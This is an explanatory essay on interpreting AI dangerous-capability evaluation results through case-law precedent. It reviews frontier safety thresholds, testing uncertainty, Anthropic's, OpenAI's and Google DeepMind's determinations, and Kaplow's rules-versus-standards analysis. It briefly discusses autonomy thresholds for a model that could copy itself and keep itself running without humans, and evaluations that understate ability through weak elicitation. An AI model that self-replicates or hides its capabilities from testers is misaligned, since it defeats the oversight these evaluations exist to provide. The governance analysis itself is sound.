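# Using case-law precedent to interpret AI evaluation results

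## Evaluations, thresholds and precedent: the basic ideas

AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and then decide what they must do in response to the results. Most companies with a published policy describe a level of ability in advance and promise stronger protections if a model reaches it. Under case-law precedent, a person or panel would instead rule on each disputed result, publish the reasons, and make later rulings consistent with earlier ones or explain why they differ. Courts in England, the United States and other common-law countries have long worked this way. Applying the method to AI evaluations is still only an idea, and most of the evidence about it comes from other fields.

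### An invented case

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. It runs twelve quick automated tests, mostly written questions about laboratory work, and the model passes ten. It also runs a slower study, in which sixty volunteers with basic training spend eight weeks on harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in the dangerous process. Thirty may use the model and thirty have only the internet. Nine people in the first group finish the tasks, compared with six in the second. The difference is 10 percentage points, but with so few volunteers the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 points worse to 32 points better. The company's policy calls for extra protections once a model can "significantly help" such a person, so the company must decide whether these results meet that standard.

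People who disagree about the answer may disagree about what the model can do, what the policy's words mean, or what the company should do now. It helps to separate these disagreements because resolving each one takes a different kind of work.

A model's ability is a question of fact. An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do or tends to do, run to inform a decision about the model. Its result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out the model's full ability. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, admits in its public log of policy changes that some of its early evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning before answering or taking the best of several attempts. A low score may therefore reflect either limited ability or inadequate elicitation.

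Bukkapatnam and Karuturi point out in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent* that even good testers find it much easier to show that an ability is present than that it is absent. They treat the claim "the model cannot do this" as a statistical hypothesis about how often the model succeeds. In the simplest version, where trials are independent and all of them fail, a tester needs 299 trials to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. The invented study is similarly weak because it had only 30 volunteers in each group. The company would need about 290 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%.

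A model can also succeed at a task without adding much danger in the real world. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes a model's performance on a task from how much that performance changes a credible route to harm. Someone who gets excellent answers from a model but still lacks materials or equipment may be hardly any closer to having a weapon.

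More testing would narrow this uncertainty, but it would not settle what the policy means. Even if a huge study fixed the gain at exactly 10 points, the company would still have to decide whether 10 points is "significant". That word is part of a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, described in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine of twelve published company policies. Many depend on a word of degree. Anthropic refers to significant help, OpenAI to "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021, and Microsoft to "meaningful uplift".

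Lawyers would call these standards. A standard leaves the meaning of a word like "adequate" or "significant" to whoever applies it, while a rule states the requirement in advance ("a gain of 15 points or more"). Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored company policies against 65 criteria from established risk management in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the team concluded that vague commitments make company decisions hard to predict.

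One response is to write better rules. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful* (2025) argues that experts should define and agree on thresholds while they design an evaluation, because a dispute then does far less damage than one over the final results. This is sound advice where people know enough to follow it. But Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot currently specify in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a risk threshold.

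Safeguards are the protections that a developer puts around a model, such as security against theft of the model or filters that block dangerous requests. An if-then commitment is a promise to put particular safeguards in place if a model crosses a particular threshold. The idea goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which asked developers to state what level of ability they could handle safely and when they would have to stop until their protections improved. A determination is the developer's own decision on whether its model has crossed a threshold.

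Much in the invented case depends on who bears the burden of proof. An inconclusive study counts against release if the company must show that the model is safe, but changes nothing if a critic must show that it is dangerous. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, place the burden on the company. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise.

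### How common-law precedent works

In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland, and said afterwards that the bottle had held a decomposed snail. A friend had paid for the drink, so Donoghue had no contract with the seller, and she sued the manufacturer. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for her in 1932 by three votes to two. It held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the eventual consumer if the product reaches that person as it left the factory, with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way. The judges assumed for their ruling that Donoghue's allegations were true, and no trial ever established whether the bottle had held a snail.

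The part of a judgment that binds later courts is the reason the court needed to reach its result on the facts of the case (lawyers call it the *ratio decidendi*). Anything else is a remark, or *obiter dictum*, which later courts may find useful but need not follow. The two can be hard to tell apart. Lord Atkin, one of the majority, also wrote that people must take care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone their acts closely and directly affect. The court did not need so wide a principle to decide a case about a bottle, and judges argued for decades over how widely it applied.

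Later courts followed the ruling where they saw no difference that mattered. In 1935 a maker of woollen underwear, whose product had given a customer a skin disease, argued that the ruling did not apply because it sold its garments in paper packets rather than sealed bottles. The judges found this irrelevant because the chemical that did the harm had reached the wearer unchanged. In 1936 an English court declined to apply the ruling to a car windscreen that had shattered about a year after purchase. It reasoned that the fitter might have strained the glass and that there had been time to examine it. When a court distinguishes a precedent in this way, it leaves the precedent standing but finds that the new case differs in a way that matters. A court that overrules a precedent goes further and declares that the earlier ruling was wrong and no longer binds. The House of Lords did this in 1990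 to its own 1977 decision on the liability of local councils for defective buildings.

All this concerns binding precedent, which a court must follow because of its place in the hierarchy. A court may also follow persuasive precedent, but only if it finds the reasoning convincing. Lord Atkin, for example, drew support from a 1916 New York decision about a car with a defective wheel, which did not bind British courts. Civil-law countries such as France traditionally give a single ruling less force than common-law countries do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares legal precedent with AI training, notes a civil-law doctrine under which something like binding precedent can emerge, but only after a long series of similar decisions.

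Suppose the invented company's case goes to an adjudicator, a person or panel with authority to decide what a set of evaluation results requires. The record is the evidence and arguments available to the adjudicator when it rules, and a safety case could form the core of it. The ruling is the decision on that one case, together with the reasons. In this example, the adjudicator rules that the model has crossed the threshold because most quick tests were positive and the only slow study was too small to exclude a doubling of the success rate. It adds that it would probably take the same view of cyberattacks. The ruling becomes a precedent, which means later adjudicators must apply the same reason or explain why they do not. The comment on cyberattacks is a remark, which later adjudicators don't have to follow.

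A second company arrives with a model that passes eleven of the twelve quick tests. Its slow study had 300 volunteers in each group, of whom 63 finished with the model and 60 without, so the interval runs only from about 5 points worse to 7 points better. The panel can distinguish the first ruling because the size of the study was one of its factors, meaning facts about a case that count for or against one outcome. If researchers later found that the quick tests don't predict laboratory success, the panel might overrule the first decision. If a dozen rulings followed one pattern, the company could write that pattern into its policy as a rule, which lawyers call codification. Legal theorists have built formal models for the harder question of how tightly one ruling should constrain the next.

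### Practices that resemble the method

The closest existing proposal to using precedent to interpret evaluation results is *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026). Under this proposal, AI companies would set up internal courts of perhaps five to seven full-time staff to interpret the written principles that guide their models. Users would flag doubtful responses, outsiders could submit briefs, and the published opinions would serve both as training examples for the next model and as a reference for models in use. These rulings would guide how a model behaves, whereas rulings on evaluation results would guide what a company does about a model and would not need to be used in training.

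Lawsuits over harm from AI produce legal precedent, but usually after the damage has occurred. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radio receivers, although few tugs carried them at the time. The decision shows that a court may demand more care than is customary in an industry, but the court considered the question only after the barges had sunk. An evaluation panel would rule before release, on evidence of what might happen. Courts may also have to interpret safety frameworks, as a panel would. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but as Stelling and colleagues observe, what counts as a violation is still unclear, and a judge may one day have to decide what a term such as "significantly" means.

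A record of past decisions becomes precedent only if whoever makes the next decision has to follow the last one or give reasons for departing from it, and if outsiders can check whether this happened. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic recorded in its log its determination that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and conceded that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Such entries are useful raw material for precedent, but they are not precedent on their own.

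### Measuring consistency and adaptability

Consistency means that like cases get like outcomes, whoever decides them. One way to measure it is to give the same record to several adjudicators who cannot confer and count how often any two reach the same outcome. Raw agreement can mislead. If each adjudicator answers "not crossed" at random 90% of the time, two of them will agree in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²) without having read a page. Statisticians correct for this with a coefficient called kappa:

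κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 85% would then yield a kappa of only about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. A second check measures consistency over time. Outside readers pick pairs of past cases that have the same factors and count how many pairs had matching outcomes.

Adaptability, which is harder to measure, means that decisions stay sensible when new kinds of model, test or risk appear. A researcher could collect the cases with a feature that no earlier case had, ask experts in hindsight whether each outcome was reasonable, and record how long it took to reach a settled answer. Counting revisions of the written policy is a poor substitute. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, which might mean that the company was learning quickly or that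 the text kept failing. Stelling and colleagues warn that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakening of commitments unless changes and the reasons for them are logged.

Neither consistency nor adaptability is enough alone. A panel that answered "not crossed" in every case would be perfectly consistent, and a panel that ignored its earlier decisions could adapt to anything while treating similar companies differently. A fair comparison would apply both fixed thresholds and precedent to the same cases and score each method on both measures.

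### Whether anyone does this already

As of December 2026, no body appears to decide AI evaluation results by formal precedent. The United States has come closest to having an official adjudicator. Under an executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency determines, partly using classified benchmarks, whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a standard for the designation and provides for sharing results with developers only "as appropriate", so developers have little means of challenging it. The White House finalised the accompanying framework for testing models in August but had not released it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI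 models remains hidden* (2026) reported. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered. The agency may well treat similar models alike, but outsiders cannot check whether it does, and developers cannot cite earlier rulings they have not seen.

The European Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but MLex, a regulatory news service, describes its task as advising the EU and national authorities on applying the rules. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 an industry-funded American body to test models before release, modelled partly on the US securities industry's self-regulator. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally determine which developers' safety arguments are adequate. These examples show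 who might judge, but none yet provides a body of rulings.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over what users may post on the company's platforms, is the technology industry's best-known private court, but it offers only a weak model of precedent. Darmon and Reed count fewer than 250 decisions in five years. Each decision applied only to other posts with "identical content with parallel context", so even a well-reasoned one settled very few other cases.

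## What happened when fixed thresholds met ambiguous results

The argument for fixed thresholds is that a company sets them before it is under pressure to release a particular model. When Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, nobody knew which product a threshold might delay or how much money the delay would cost. Developers who have spent months on a finished model, with customers waiting and rivals close behind, tend to find reasons to read an unclear result as a pass. A threshold written down earlier gives an employee with doubts something to cite, and it lets governments, customers and competitors predict what the company will do.

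There is some evidence that this worked. Anthropic says it built better classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, because its own standard required them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, count eleven companies that followed Anthropic's lead. They add that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

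A threshold works only if it marks the right thing and testers can tell when a model has reached it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses the tension between these two conditions. A risk threshold states directly how much risk a company will accept, for example that a model must not raise the chance of a certain amount of criminal damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. This is more principled because it concerns the harm itself, but evaluators struggle to estimate the figure reliably. A capability threshold is easier to test but further removed from the harm. The paper recommends using risk thresholds to decide where to set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for actual decisions. That advice assumes that testers can measure the capability, and in Anthropic's evaluations for biological weapons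 they couldn't.

### The first version and the first crossing

Anthropic's 2023 policy linked levels of ability to sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could give real help with weapons. Anthropic defined these two in detail and deliberately left ASL-4 and above mostly blank until it better understood what such models could do. It would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. The policy also required a round of evaluations every three months, with a safety margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

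Much of this detail lasted about a year. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Its staff had also replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy, although an ambiguous clause could be read as requiring them to amend the policy first. The new version of the policy clarified the clause and dropped the margin, because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. It also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, instead of naming the tests in advance.

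The same revision, in October 2024, greatly weakened one threshold. Under the 2023 text, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards. Under the new text, it would trigger only more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not require ASL-3. Each of these changes is defensible, but together they shifted much of the decision from the text to the people applying it.

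Anthropic faced its first hard case in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The model's *System card* describes evidence including volunteer trials, written tests of biological knowledge and sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic did not find that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule out that the model gave significant help to people with basic training. Because the burden of proof was on showing that the model was below the threshold, the company treated the unclear result as if the model had crossed it and deployed the model under ASL-3 safeguards.

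In the same month, Anthropic narrowed what ASL-3 required. The security standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and a revision on 14 May also excluded all other sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the danger came mainly from many users getting round the filters, and few employees would be able to steal a model anyway. This reasoning may well be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it had to meet the standard.

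### Quick tests and slow studies

Anthropic expected further testing to clear up the doubt about Opus 4, but the doubt remained. In February 2026 the company described a "zone of ambiguity" around its biological threshold. Because its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either.

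A test can stop being useful when most harmless models also pass it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose testers believe there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass a written test 99% of the time. If harmless models pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the estimate from 30% to 68%, and a fail lowers it to under 1%. Now suppose harmless models have learned from the same textbooks and pass 90% of the time. A pass then barely raises the estimate, from 30% to 32%. A fail would still be reassuring, but advanced models now seldom fail.

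Slower studies ought to fill the gap, because they measure whether people actually get further with a model's help. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. In 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. A study with eight weeks of laboratory work, plus time to recruit volunteers and analyse the results, would be hard to complete for one model before the next appeared. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, still cited a study of 2025 models. That study found an uplift of 1.42 times, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

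This delay affects reassuring results more than alarming ones. If volunteers do much better with an old model, a stronger successor with the same safeguards probably helps them at least as much, so the alarming result remains useful. A reassuring result goes out of date because the successor may help with the step where the old model failed. A developer that wants to show its newest model is safe therefore has to repeat the study each time it builds a stronger one.

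Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, now thinks the early policies were wrong to assume that a model would cross a recognisable line early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk and late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. More than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, it had no compelling evidence that the risk from its models was high, but it still could not show that the risk was low.

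The policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 reflects this view. It removed the implied promise to pause and turned the most demanding safeguards into industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic does not commit to meeting alone. It also introduced regular Risk Reports, which give an overall judgement of risk and the reasons for it. The policy still has thresholds, but crossing one now has fewer automatic consequences.

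### The threshold for novel weapons

The dispute over Opus 4 concerned known weapons. A second, higher threshold has since caused more trouble, partly because its wording has changed. Anthropic introduced it in March 2025 for models that could substantially improve weapons development by moderately resourced state programmes. In November 2025 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross it, though the *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) attached a caveat to that finding. The February 2026 rewrite then divided the subject into known weapons (CB-1) and novel weapons (CB-2).

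On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold, saying the change was "to better track the threat model of concern". *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an automated summary by the document-tracking service ConductAtlas, describes the old text as focused on help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. According to the summary, Anthropic presented the change as a clarification.

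Under the new text, a model crosses the threshold if it can substitute for the experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to making such weapons. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The model must enable that team to complete every step, from design to use, of a weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The model's effect is measured against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

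This version is clearer about the team, the missing expert and the baseline. It is probably also harder to meet, because the model must supply something the team could not do without. A model that made a capable team much faster could arguably have crossed the old threshold. Mowshowitz thinks replacing scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path.

Two days after the change took effect, Anthropic published its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concluded overall that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable existing one, so the evaluation did little to test the new wording. Mythos 5 was a harder case. In June Anthropic determined that it fell below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards,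 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Under the old wording, as ConductAtlas summarises it, that last finding would have been strong evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. It might not have been enough, because a well-resourced team is not quite the same as a moderately resourced one. The timing also does not prove that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model. The change was convenient, but the company also had a respectable reason for it. Mowshowitz thinks one half of Anthropic moved the goalposts while the other half took the danger extremely seriously.

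Anthropic releases the same underlying model under two names, Fable for general use and Mythos for vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because dangerous tasks can look like ordinary research. For a model over the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic's policy commits it to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider range of uses. Its filters therefore roughly matched what it had promised for a model over the threshold, even though it had determined that this model was not over it. In August it cut the blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

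Later determinations followed the same pattern. In July Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In September it reached the same conclusions about Mythos 5.1, though it held the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that this determination depended mostly on sessions in which people probed the model and it failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical advice. The outside reviewers knew of no new automated test for CB-2 that Anthropic had introduced since May. A determination based on such sessions depends heavily on who probes the model and what they regard as expert-level, so two competent panels might disagree.

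The two latest determinations in Anthropic's system cards also fit the pattern. In September the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the threshold for known weapons, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic kept its two versions separate, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone with strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research must apply for Mythos.

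### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other developers have handled the same kind of uncertainty differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels. A model is "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process without human intervention. High capability requires safeguards before release, and Critical capability requires them during development as well.

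In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it chose to treat the release as High and activated the safeguards. Anthropic had done something similar with Opus 4 two months earlier.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an alert threshold below each one so that it can look more closely at a model with strong test results before the model reaches the level. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the level for biological and similar weapons if it helps actors with low to medium resources in a way that adds to expected harm on a severe scale. In November 2025, Google determined that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level.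 The model gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but its instructions were generally not new, complete or detailed enough to make such actors significantly more capable.

These were different systems, so the opposite outcomes do not prove that the companies were inconsistent, but their reasoning did differ. OpenAI lacked proof that its system was dangerous and treated it as dangerous anyway, while Google examined what its model could provide and found it insufficient. A model with middling results might receive extra safeguards at one company and not at the other, even if both applied their policies in good faith. Neither company is obliged to consider how the other resolved a similar case.

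### Whether to honour a threshold that seems wrong

Mowshowitz has come to take company thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the result. If a model stays below the threshold but is obviously dangerous in the way the threshold was meant to capture, Mowshowitz expects the company to treat it as having crossed. The treatment of Fable 5 looks much like the second case, and the 2024 change to the self-copying threshold looks like the first, although no model had yet crossed that threshold.

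Mowshowitz would still like companies to honour a threshold when they think a particular crossing should not count. A commitment does little if it applies only when the company would have acted the same way without it, and a company rushing towards a release is likely to rationalise. Mowshowitz thinks companies should be able to change thresholds, because developers would never dare to write a strict rule if they could never relax it. But changes should require much stronger evidence than they do now, especially when a particular model is awaiting release, and companies should accept some real disadvantages to keep even a rule they have come to think is foolish. Mowshowitz also grants that Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions so far look good.

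Anthropic replies that the risk depends on every developer. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky also argues that a strict threshold can corrupt the assessment of whether a model has crossed it. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Karnofsky also warns that a company that makes commitments before it understands a risk may be forced to spend a lot for little safety.

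Williams and Freund were unhappy with the new policy at first but later accepted it. They think Anthropic had three choices. It could keep its promise to pause and actually pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause, which by the second version of the policy allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. That would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer this last choice because they think it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that nobody will follow.

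They still see real losses. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny, but a report that admits high risk while defending a release will not draw the same scrutiny. Many people thought the promise was binding, and some have lost trust in Anthropic's newer promises. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without copying the reports. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and judges its own progress in most cases.

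Karnofsky's argument about incentives is persuasive where crossing a threshold would be ruinous, but less so for CB-2 under the current policy. A crossing would require Anthropic to use its existing protections more widely, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share them with policymakers, but it would not require a pause. If declaring a crossing has such mild consequences, a company has less excuse for not declaring one in a doubtful case, and Mowshowitz's position becomes easier to accept. Blocking biologists' questions still has a commercial cost, but Anthropic accepted most of it in June without declaring a crossing.

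### Interpretation without precedent

Anthropic's thresholds now work more like standards than rules. The duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy that sets them, include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The company also reasons from earlier cases. It assessed Opus 4.8 by comparing it with a stronger model it had already examined, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5, and released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards of an earlier Fable model.

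However, no clause in version 3.4 of the policy requires Anthropic to read "significantly help" in June the same way it did in February, or to give reasons if it reads the words differently. The policy does require each Risk Report to discuss whether models have crossed the relevant thresholds, and to review notable changes in safeguards and certain past decisions to use models internally. Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis when a significantly more capable model appears between reports.

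Anthropic sometimes corrects itself in public. Mowshowitz notes that in the August 2026 report it changed its description of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". That resembles overruling, but the company could have left the old description alone. The June determination on Mythos 5 is similarly uncertain as precedent. If a later model also gives significant help to a well-resourced team without replacing a world-leading specialist, Anthropic may follow that determination, distinguish it or disregard it, and its policy does not require it to say which.

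## When to settle the answer in advance and when to decide case by case

Anthropic could reduce the guesswork in its thresholds by writing them in more detail. Whether that would be worth the effort depends partly on how often anyone would use the detail. *Rules Versus Standards*, by the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992), gives the usual analysis of this choice. A rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the answer before any case arises. But under a standard, someone has to work out the answer in each case, so a rule takes less work overall if there are enough similar cases.

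### How Kaplow compares rules and standards

In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (1997) treats the difference between a rule and a standard as a matter of degree. Suppose a law forbids the release of "hazardous" substances into the water supply. If everyone knows that the court will rely on a recent government study of dangerous chemicals, "hazardous" works almost like a list of banned substances. Similarly, "significantly help" would become more like a rule if developers knew which kinds of study an adjudicator would find convincing, even if nobody changed the wording.

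Kaplow argues that rules can give more finely judged answers than standards. A standard lets a judge consider everything, but judges and parties have limited time and money. A tax code is far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what a person ought to pay. Likewise, a panel that spent an afternoon on each AI model might reach cruder decisions than a carefully written threshold would give.

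Rules work best when the same situation keeps coming up. Thousands of dry cleaners use similar fluids, so a regulator should tell them how to dispose of the fluids rather than leave each one to study the chemistry. For a chemical that hardly anyone uses, much of the work of writing a detailed rule may be wasted. Kaplow measures frequency by how often people do what the law governs, which may be far more often than they go to court over it. A clear rule can guide many people who never have a dispute.

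### The break-even number of cases

Suppose that drafting costs F_r for a rule and F_s for a standard, and that each case then costs c_r under the rule and c_s under the standard. The total for N cases is F_r + N × c_r under the rule and F_s + N × c_s under the standard. The rule is cheaper once

N > (F_r − F_s) / (c_s − c_r)

In a hypothetical example, the rule takes 100 days of expert work to draft and 1 day per case to apply, while the standard takes 20 days to draft and 5 days per case to apply. The two methods take the same total time, 120 days, at (100 − 20) / (5 − 1) = 20 cases. The standard takes less work if there are fewer cases, and the rule takes less if there are more.

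A numerical threshold can take very little work to apply. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) tests whether AI is speeding up AI research by comparing the growth in a combined benchmark score with a baseline, and sets the limit at 5 times the baseline. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a few partners in April 2026, the score had risen from 145 to 161 since the previous November. That growth was about 2.66 times the baseline, which is below the limit. Anyone who has the scores and dates can repeat the calculation. However, the paper took approximate scores from Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic adapts a public index from the research group Epoch AI but uses a different set of benchmarks. Drafting a threshold therefore includes getting everyone to agree on the inputs.

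Precedent falls between the two methods. Kaplow describes it as converting a standard into a rule, perhaps only partially. Suppose the first 8 rulings take 5 days each, and later ones take only 2 because the panel can rely on the earlier reasoning. Twenty cases then take 20 + (8 × 5) + (12 × 2) = 84 days, compared with 120 for either the rule or the bare standard. After 56 cases, the rule takes less time overall because each case takes 1 day instead of 2.

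Kaplow is less enthusiastic about precedent than this calculation suggests. A court that sets a precedent still has to do the work of writing a rule, and people have no guidance until it does. Waiting makes sense if it brings better information, but many courts learn little by waiting because each case gives them only one data point. A well-designed study might have answered the question years earlier.

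This objection is strong when someone could run the study now. A panel should not wait for a dozen disputes to learn whether a written biology test predicts success in the laboratory. The objection is weaker when the evidence depends on a model that does not exist yet, or when a study takes so long that stronger models appear before it ends, as happened with Anthropic's laboratory trial.

### When models change quickly

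The figures so far assume that an answer stays useful. Economists have compared a body of precedent to machinery that wears out, and AI models change fast enough to make rules obsolete too. Suppose that new kinds of model make both the detailed rule and the precedents obsolete after every 5 cases. Over 20 cases the company has to draft the rule four times, so the rule takes (4 × 100) + (20 × 1) = 420 days. The panel never gets past its first 8 slow rulings, so precedent takes 20 + (20 × 5) = 120 days, the same as having no precedents at all.

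| Total cost of 20 cases, in days | Nothing expires | Expiry after every 10 cases | Expiry after every 5 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | 120 | 220 | 420 |
| Bare standard | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Standard with precedent | 84 | 108 | 120 |

Rapid change hurts rules most, but it also eliminates the savings that precedent provides. With these numbers, a rule has to last for more than 25 cases to beat a bare standard in the long run, and for more than 76 to beat precedents that last equally long.

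The example makes rules look worse than they are in one respect, because revising a rule usually takes less work than writing the first draft. Kaplow notes that legislators often revise tax codes, and that fields governed heavily by rules do not obviously change more slowly than fields governed by judges. The example also favors standards by assuming that broad wording never needs replacing. Anthropic reworded its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, even though it was already closer to a standard than a rule.

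Regulators could use different methods for new and familiar models. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases suit the most advanced models, because the industry is changing quickly and nobody understands it well. Regulators could then use those cases to identify good practice and write precise rules for later models of similar ability. By then more developers can build such models, so the same question arises more often, and regulators have had time to settle on an answer. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) adds that legislation, regulation and voluntary standards need not be equally specific. For example, a law could require "adequate" safeguards while an industry standard, which is easier to revise, lists particular tests.

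### The cost of wrong decisions

The formula counts the work of deciding and leaves out the harm from deciding wrongly. It also leaves out the value of a commitment that a company finds hard to escape. Kaplow's full analysis does consider how the law changes behaviour, and a simple version of that is easy to add. Let e_r and e_s be the average harm per case from mistakes under the rule and the standard. The break-even point becomes

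N > (F_r − F_s) / ((c_s + e_s) − (c_r + e_r))

Suppose each wrong decision does harm equivalent to 50 days of work. If the rule gives the wrong answer in one case in ten, it adds an average of 5 days of harm per case. If a panel is wrong one time in twenty, it adds 2.5. Including these errors moves the break-even point from 20 cases to 54. If the rule is wrong one time in five, the average total of work and harm is 11 days per case under the rule and 7.5 under the standard, so the rule would not be worth writing for any number of cases.

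These error rates are invented, and they could easily be reversed if a panel were rushed or its members disagreed. But the harm from a mistake about a biological weapon would far exceed the cost of a few weeks of expert work, so the drafting and hearing costs hardly matter. For the most serious risks, the better method is the one that leads to fewer dangerous mistakes, even if it is expensive.

Averages also hide whether a mistake can be corrected. If a panel wrongly delays a model, it can allow the release a month later, and the developer loses a month's income. If it wrongly lets a company publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), other people will have copies that nobody can recall. Deciding case by case relies on learning from early cases, which is a poor way to learn when one early error could be catastrophic. A panel could limit this problem by requiring stronger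 safeguards until it had settled a question, much as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. That would make precedent safer but more expensive for developers, especially if most of the doubtful models turned out to be harmless.

### Knowing the requirement in time

Developers have to plan before anyone rules on their models. Kaplow argues that when rules are clear, fewer people give up a harmless activity for fear of punishment, and fewer go ahead with a harmful one because they wrongly think it is allowed.

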